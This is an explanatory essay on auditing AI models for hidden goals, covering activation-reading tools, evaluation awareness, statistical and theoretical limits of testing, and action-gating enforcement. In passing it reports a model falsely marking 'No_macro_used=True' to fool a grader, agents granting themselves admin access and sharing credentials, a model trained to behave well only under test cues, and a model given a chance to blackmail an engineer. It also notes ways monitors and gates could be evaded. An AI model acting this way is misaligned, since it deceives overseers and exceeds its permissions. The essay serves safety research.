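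The 26% may simply reflect the model recognising SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public benchmark made from real software problems. Some of the flagged descriptions named the benchmark, though the verbaliser, a copy of the same model, might have recognised the format itself and added the name. A model that recognises a set of coding problems has less reason to hide anything than one that suspects its behaviour is being tested. The 26% therefore should not be treated as the share of problems on which Claude secretly suspected such a test.

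Two experiments give better evidence that the measure responds to suspicion in general. The share of flagged transcripts rose when the researchers strengthened a pattern in the activations that they associated with being tested, and fell when they weakened it. They also rewrote the prompts in 11 sets of tests to sound more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The flagged share fell or stayed the same in every set, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

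The percentages are still a poor estimate of how often a model suspects a test. In a scenario that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's text did. The 50 tokens often fell outside the passage where Claude stated its suspicion, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion. The figures are more useful for comparing tests.

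### Suspicion and behaviour in newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 is now an old model, and evidence about newer ones comes from other kinds of measurement. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December, gives automated misalignment scores for recent Claude models, which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that the models' growing awareness of tests complicates this apparent improvement. Lower scores could mean better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

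A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks the gap may be partly due to what models believe a test measures. For instance, a model might ignore a warning if it thinks the test rewards persistence. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But a developer who knows only that a model suspected a test can't tell whether the result makes the model look better or worse than it would be in production.

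### Evidence about motives

Descriptions can also suggest why a model acted. During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanation in a simpler case, asking Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its standing instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and added the resulting change to the model's activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. The result is good evidence that the reward influenced the model's answer,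 although small changes to the set-up altered the behaviour and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

In a third case, an investigator could easily have misread the model's motive. Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. One description of its internal activity referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Another method showed that the model had already worked out 491 and was relying on that result more than on the tool. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

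### Questions for an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a model that answers specific questions about another model's activations. For example, Anthropic describes a test based on the game Taboo, in which the target model has learned to give hints about a secret word but never say it. Researchers feed activations from the start of the target's reply into the oracle and ask, "What is the secret word?"

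To teach the oracle this skill, researchers need questions with known answers. In one type of training, they tell the target to act like a pirate, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer questions about how the target will behave. They also train the oracle to answer yes-or-no questions about a text and to identify the words before or after a token. Anthropic's oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, although the researchers had trained them on the targets' original versions, before anyone planted the secrets.

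Natural language autoencoders don't need such question-and-answer pairs after their initial training on summaries. They can also reveal things nobody thought to ask about, whereas an oracle suits an investigator who already has a suspicion to check.

Asking whether the furniture shop's invoice agent wanted to provoke a dispute could lead the oracle to make up a plausible answer. Even an answer that sounds accurate might reflect the oracle's own reasoning rather than the agent's. Anthropic gives the example of a target that has noticed several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could put the clues together and report a belief that the target never had.

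In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

### How investigators can use an unreliable translation

Natural language autoencoders also invent details at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. An investigator can catch a made-up quotation by checking the original text, but has no similar way to check a claim about what the model intended. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They use these patterns to decide what to investigate, then look for evidence using another method.

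This worked well when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions had referred to Russian long before the model replied, which suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. They led the researchers to faulty training examples that people could check for themselves, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

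Describing activations takes so much computation that investigators can examine only part of a long transcript. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation in a million-token transcript would produce 500 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to describe the activation at every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. For an incident like the Hugging Face attack, investigators would have to choose a few passages and could easily miss the one where an agent's aim was clearest.

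### Training a model against its reader

If developers train a model not to have thoughts that the autoencoder reveals, they run the same risk as when they penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought. The model could keep a plan to mislead a grader while its activations change so that the verbaliser no longer describes the plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this danger while training the autoencoder by keeping the target unchanged. But a developer that repeatedly adjusts a model's training until the descriptions look harmless may end up with a version that the autoencoder describes incorrectly. Developers should therefore keep the descriptions out of training rewards and reserve at least one other tool for checks that do not influence training.

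### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how these interact. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes why such work disappointed many researchers. Individual neurons did not seem to match individual concepts, so researchers looked for features spread across several neurons. Different teams then got different maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text.

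In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also needs to investigate real incidents, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith calls a "strategic pivot" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

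Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding a model's individual parts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main function, and his preliminary estimate for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B is roughly 90%. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but thinks some of the reaction was exaggerated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour. This is promising for finding planted goals, but if a model acquired a goal by accident, an auditor may not have a version from before that happened.

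Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases production monitors on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

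## Why tests cannot prove that a hidden goal is absent

An auditor who finds no sign of a hidden goal may have missed one. More tests reduce that risk, but mathematical results show limits on what any number of tests can establish. These results are narrower than people sometimes suggest, and some do not rule out other kinds of proof.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a developer gives the furniture shop's invoice agent n test tasks and it behaves well in all of them. If the agent misbehaves with probability p on each task, independently of the others, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest remaining value is

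p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended 3/n to surgeons who had never had a particular complication and might think they never would. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact formula for software that learns by trial and error. At a lower confidence of 90%, about 45 clean trials are enough to show that the failure rate is at most 5%.

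After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the rate of bad actions is 3 in 10,000. If the agent then handles ten million tasks a day, the tests are compatible with 3,000 bad actions a day. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one bad action a day, the developer would need 30 million clean tests.

A goal that affects only one task in a million would probably go unnoticed, because the chance that 10,000 tests would include even one such task is about 1%.

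Developers can learn more from each test by running the same prompt many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a particular bad answer, then used the riskiest prompts to predict the risk across many more. Using 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. However, the tester must choose the behaviour in advance, which is difficult when the goal is unknown.

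*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with failures nobody has thought of. It adapts a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. After every test, the developer can check how likely the next task is to reveal a new kind of failure, and stop testing when that chance is low enough. But the method still depends on somebody recognising each failure. If the invoice agent provokes disputes through polite, accurate emails, the developer might count every email as a success.

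A clean record also means less when an agent can try repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed ten separate tests of each step. The agent could make at least 169 attempts in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1% if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. OpenAI's agents often kept their progress, since they left credentials and working methods for one another.

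### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will face. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow. A good test record gives an owner in a snowy region almost no information about the next journey.

The invoice agent might provoke disputes only with customers who have complained before. Suppose such customers appear in one test in 100,000 but in half of real tasks. Then 10,000 tests would have a 90% chance of including none of them. The agent could pass every test and still misbehave five million times a day, far above the supposed limit of 3,000.

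Srivastava proves that no clever analysis of the test results can solve this problem. Let ε be the share of tests that contain the trigger, δ the share of real tasks that contain it, m the number of tests and L the extra harm when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating the average harm in real use, there is some model for which the expected error is at least

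(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

With the figures above and L = 1, this is about 0.11, so in the worst case the estimate would be wrong by 11 percentage points on average, even after 10,000 tests.

Developers can correct for differences they know about, and Li and colleagues extend their method to do so. They can also test on samples of real use. Access to the model's activations helps if the tester has a probe that recognises the trigger. Srivastava's formula implies that with a fairly good probe, scoring 0.8 where 1 is perfect, about 62,000 samples of real use would be enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger will struggle to build a probe for it.

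Correcting for the difference is hardest when the trigger is the model's own suspicion that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, trained a small open-weight model to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of a test and to behave differently when the same request lacked them. Any test with those signs would give the same results for this model as for one that always complied. Such tests can still reveal particular faults and measure how the model behaves under test conditions, but they cannot establish that it has the same aims elsewhere.

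### Two goals that fit the same choices

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal. Suppose Priya's shopping agent has placed three orders:

| Order | Bakery A | Bakery B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday cake | £32, pays £3 commission | £38, pays £1 commission | A |
| Cupcakes | £21, pays £1 commission | £18, pays £2 commission | B |
| Wedding cake | £210, pays £15 commission | £240, pays £10 commission | A |

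An agent seeking the lowest price and an agent seeking the highest commission would both make these choices. A tester could tell the two goals apart by offering a choice in which the cheaper bakery pays less commission. If the agent still chose the cheaper one, it might be honest, or it might chase commission only when the price difference is too small for Priya to notice. Another test could check for that, but other goals would still fit the results.

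Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers represent the goal as a reward function, which scores each outcome or action, and the behaviour as a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every policy then scores the same. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell narrowed the choice by preferring simple reward functions that are zero in most situations. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't prove that the agent has the simplest goal.

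Testing an agent in many settings can help reveal its goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that if an agent's choices vary randomly in a particular known way, an observer can recover its reward by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments. But the result depends on the observer knowing how the agent turns its goal into choices, and on the goal staying the same throughout.

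### When the agent can also make mistakes

Real agents often fail to do what would best serve their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what an observer can infer about an agent without knowing how rational it is. They split behaviour into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

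π = p(R)

The observer sees only the policy π, and for any reward, some planner would produce that policy. Priya's agent might want low prices and be good at finding them. It might want high prices and be so consistently bad at finding them that it always picks the cheapest cake. Or it might want nothing and choose by fixed habit. Watching for longer would not help the observer tell these possibilities apart, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

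Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour could favour the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so an agent that competently seeks low prices is about as simple as one that incompetently seeks high ones. The explanation that the agent wants nothing is also among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a human's goals and biases would be more complicated than these absurd alternatives.

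People rule out absurd explanations of behaviour by making assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a likely mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann think researchers can build such assumptions into their methods but can't derive them from behaviour alone.

A tester would be right to dismiss the idea that Priya's agent is trying to waste her money and failing. But if it buys a mediocre cake for £39 when a better one costs £30, the tester has to decide whether the agent is honest and chose badly, or picked that cake to earn commission.

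AI auditors have an advantage over people who study human preferences, because they may have the model's training data and activations as well as its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to inferring goals from behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out finding a goal with this extra evidence.

### Why Rice's theorem leaves room for proofs

Testing only samples what a program does, so a developer might prefer to analyse the program itself. Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits this approach. If a property depends only on what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether that program has it.

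The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard argument, which works as follows for an imagined checker that can always tell whether a program will output a forbidden email:

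1. Take any program X and an input for it.
2. Write a new program that runs X on that input, discards whatever X produces, and then outputs the forbidden email.
3. Ask the checker whether the new program will ever output the email.

The new program reaches the email only if X stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so it cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI. If a judge accepts some outputs and rejects others, no procedure can determine for every possible model whether its outputs will satisfy the judge.

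The theorem is about a procedure that works for every program. Proving something about one particular program can be easy, for example that a program that only adds two numbers will never send an email. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can also be useful, provided the developer runs only the programs it approves.

A language model with a fixed number of layers and a limit on its output always stops. If its input is limited too, someone could in principle try every input, so Rice's theorem does not rule out a complete check. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that checking software against exact specifications quickly becomes very hard, which makes a general method for certifying AI in open-ended use unlikely. The paper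 adds that some restricted systems and properties may still be feasible to check. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is also possible to hide behaviour that no efficient tester can find without a secret key.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "the agent never pays an account that is not on this list." The claim that an agent has no hidden goal is not exact enough, partly because people disagree about what it means for a model to have a goal.

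### Whether a model has a definite motive

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we attribute beliefs and goals to a system because this helps us predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will protect its queen without knowing its code. Dennett did not think such goals were fictions, since a person who ignored them would make worse predictions. But if two sets of goals predicted a system's behaviour equally well, he thought there might be no deeper fact about which set it had.

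On this view, we can say that the Hugging Face agents wanted to learn about the scorer if that explains many of their actions and predicts what they would have done in other circumstances. Whether Priya's agent wants low prices or commission is also a real question, because the two goals predict different choices in cases nobody has tried yet. But some models may behave too inconsistently for any goal to predict much. If so, there might be no true motive behind a strange action for an auditor to find.

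Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to measure how consistent models' failures are. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias when it keeps making the same mistake and high variance when its results differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about safety.

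The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance, even among attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

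That conclusion is too strong for hidden goals. Suppose an agent sabotages one coding task in ten and passes the other nine. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score is 0.9. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so 90% of its error counts as incoherent. The measure would barely distinguish this agent from one that makes random mistakes.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises the related objection that a very capable model could make tiny errors, mostly from variance, and still pursue its goals effectively. A reply on behalf of the study accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between attempts and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds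 of failure with different causes and remedies.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives. The models they tested are also from 2025. The study is a good reason not to assume that every failure has a motive, but it doesn't show that motives are rare.

### Proving that an agent cannot make a payment

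A developer who can't prove that an agent has no bad aim may still be able to prove that it can't take a particular bad action. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies software gates that examine each action before an agent takes it. In one example, an assistant may transfer money, but only up to a daily cap for each recipient.

Suppose the cap is £40. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient, starting at zero each day, and allows a payment only if the new total would be £40 or less. If the agent has already paid a bakery £25, the gate blocks a further £20 but allows £15. The total starts below the cap and no permitted payment can take it above the cap, so it never exceeds £40. This proof holds for every possible sequence of requests, whether the agent is honest, confused or trying to steal, and even if it behaves differently during tests.

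Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a gate, because the gate only has to check the next payment, not predict what the agent will do. Ray proves that gates like this can enforce rules that are broken at a definite moment, provided the gate can store and check the necessary facts. One such rule is a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. A gate can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it can't take back a payment if the confirmation never comes.

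The guarantee covers only the rule as written. With a cap of £40 per recipient, an agent could still pay £40 to each of a thousand accounts, so the operator would also need to cap total spending. The guarantee also holds only if every payment passes through the gate and the agent cannot change the gate's records or clock. OpenAI's agents, which made themselves administrators of Artifactory, might have been able to switch off a gate that ran there.

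The proof also stops working when a rule depends on judgement. Ray's assistant must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Software can check the list exactly, but another model may have to judge whether a message contains personal information, and it will sometimes be wrong. A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate messages. Developers can use known violations to set a limit on the average rate of misses, but the limit is reliable only if future violations resemble those examples, and they won't if an agent rewords its messages to get past the judge. In some cases, developers can meet the limit only by blocking every message.

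A ban on personal attacks in blog posts, such as MJ Rathbun's on Scott Shambaugh, would have the same weakness.
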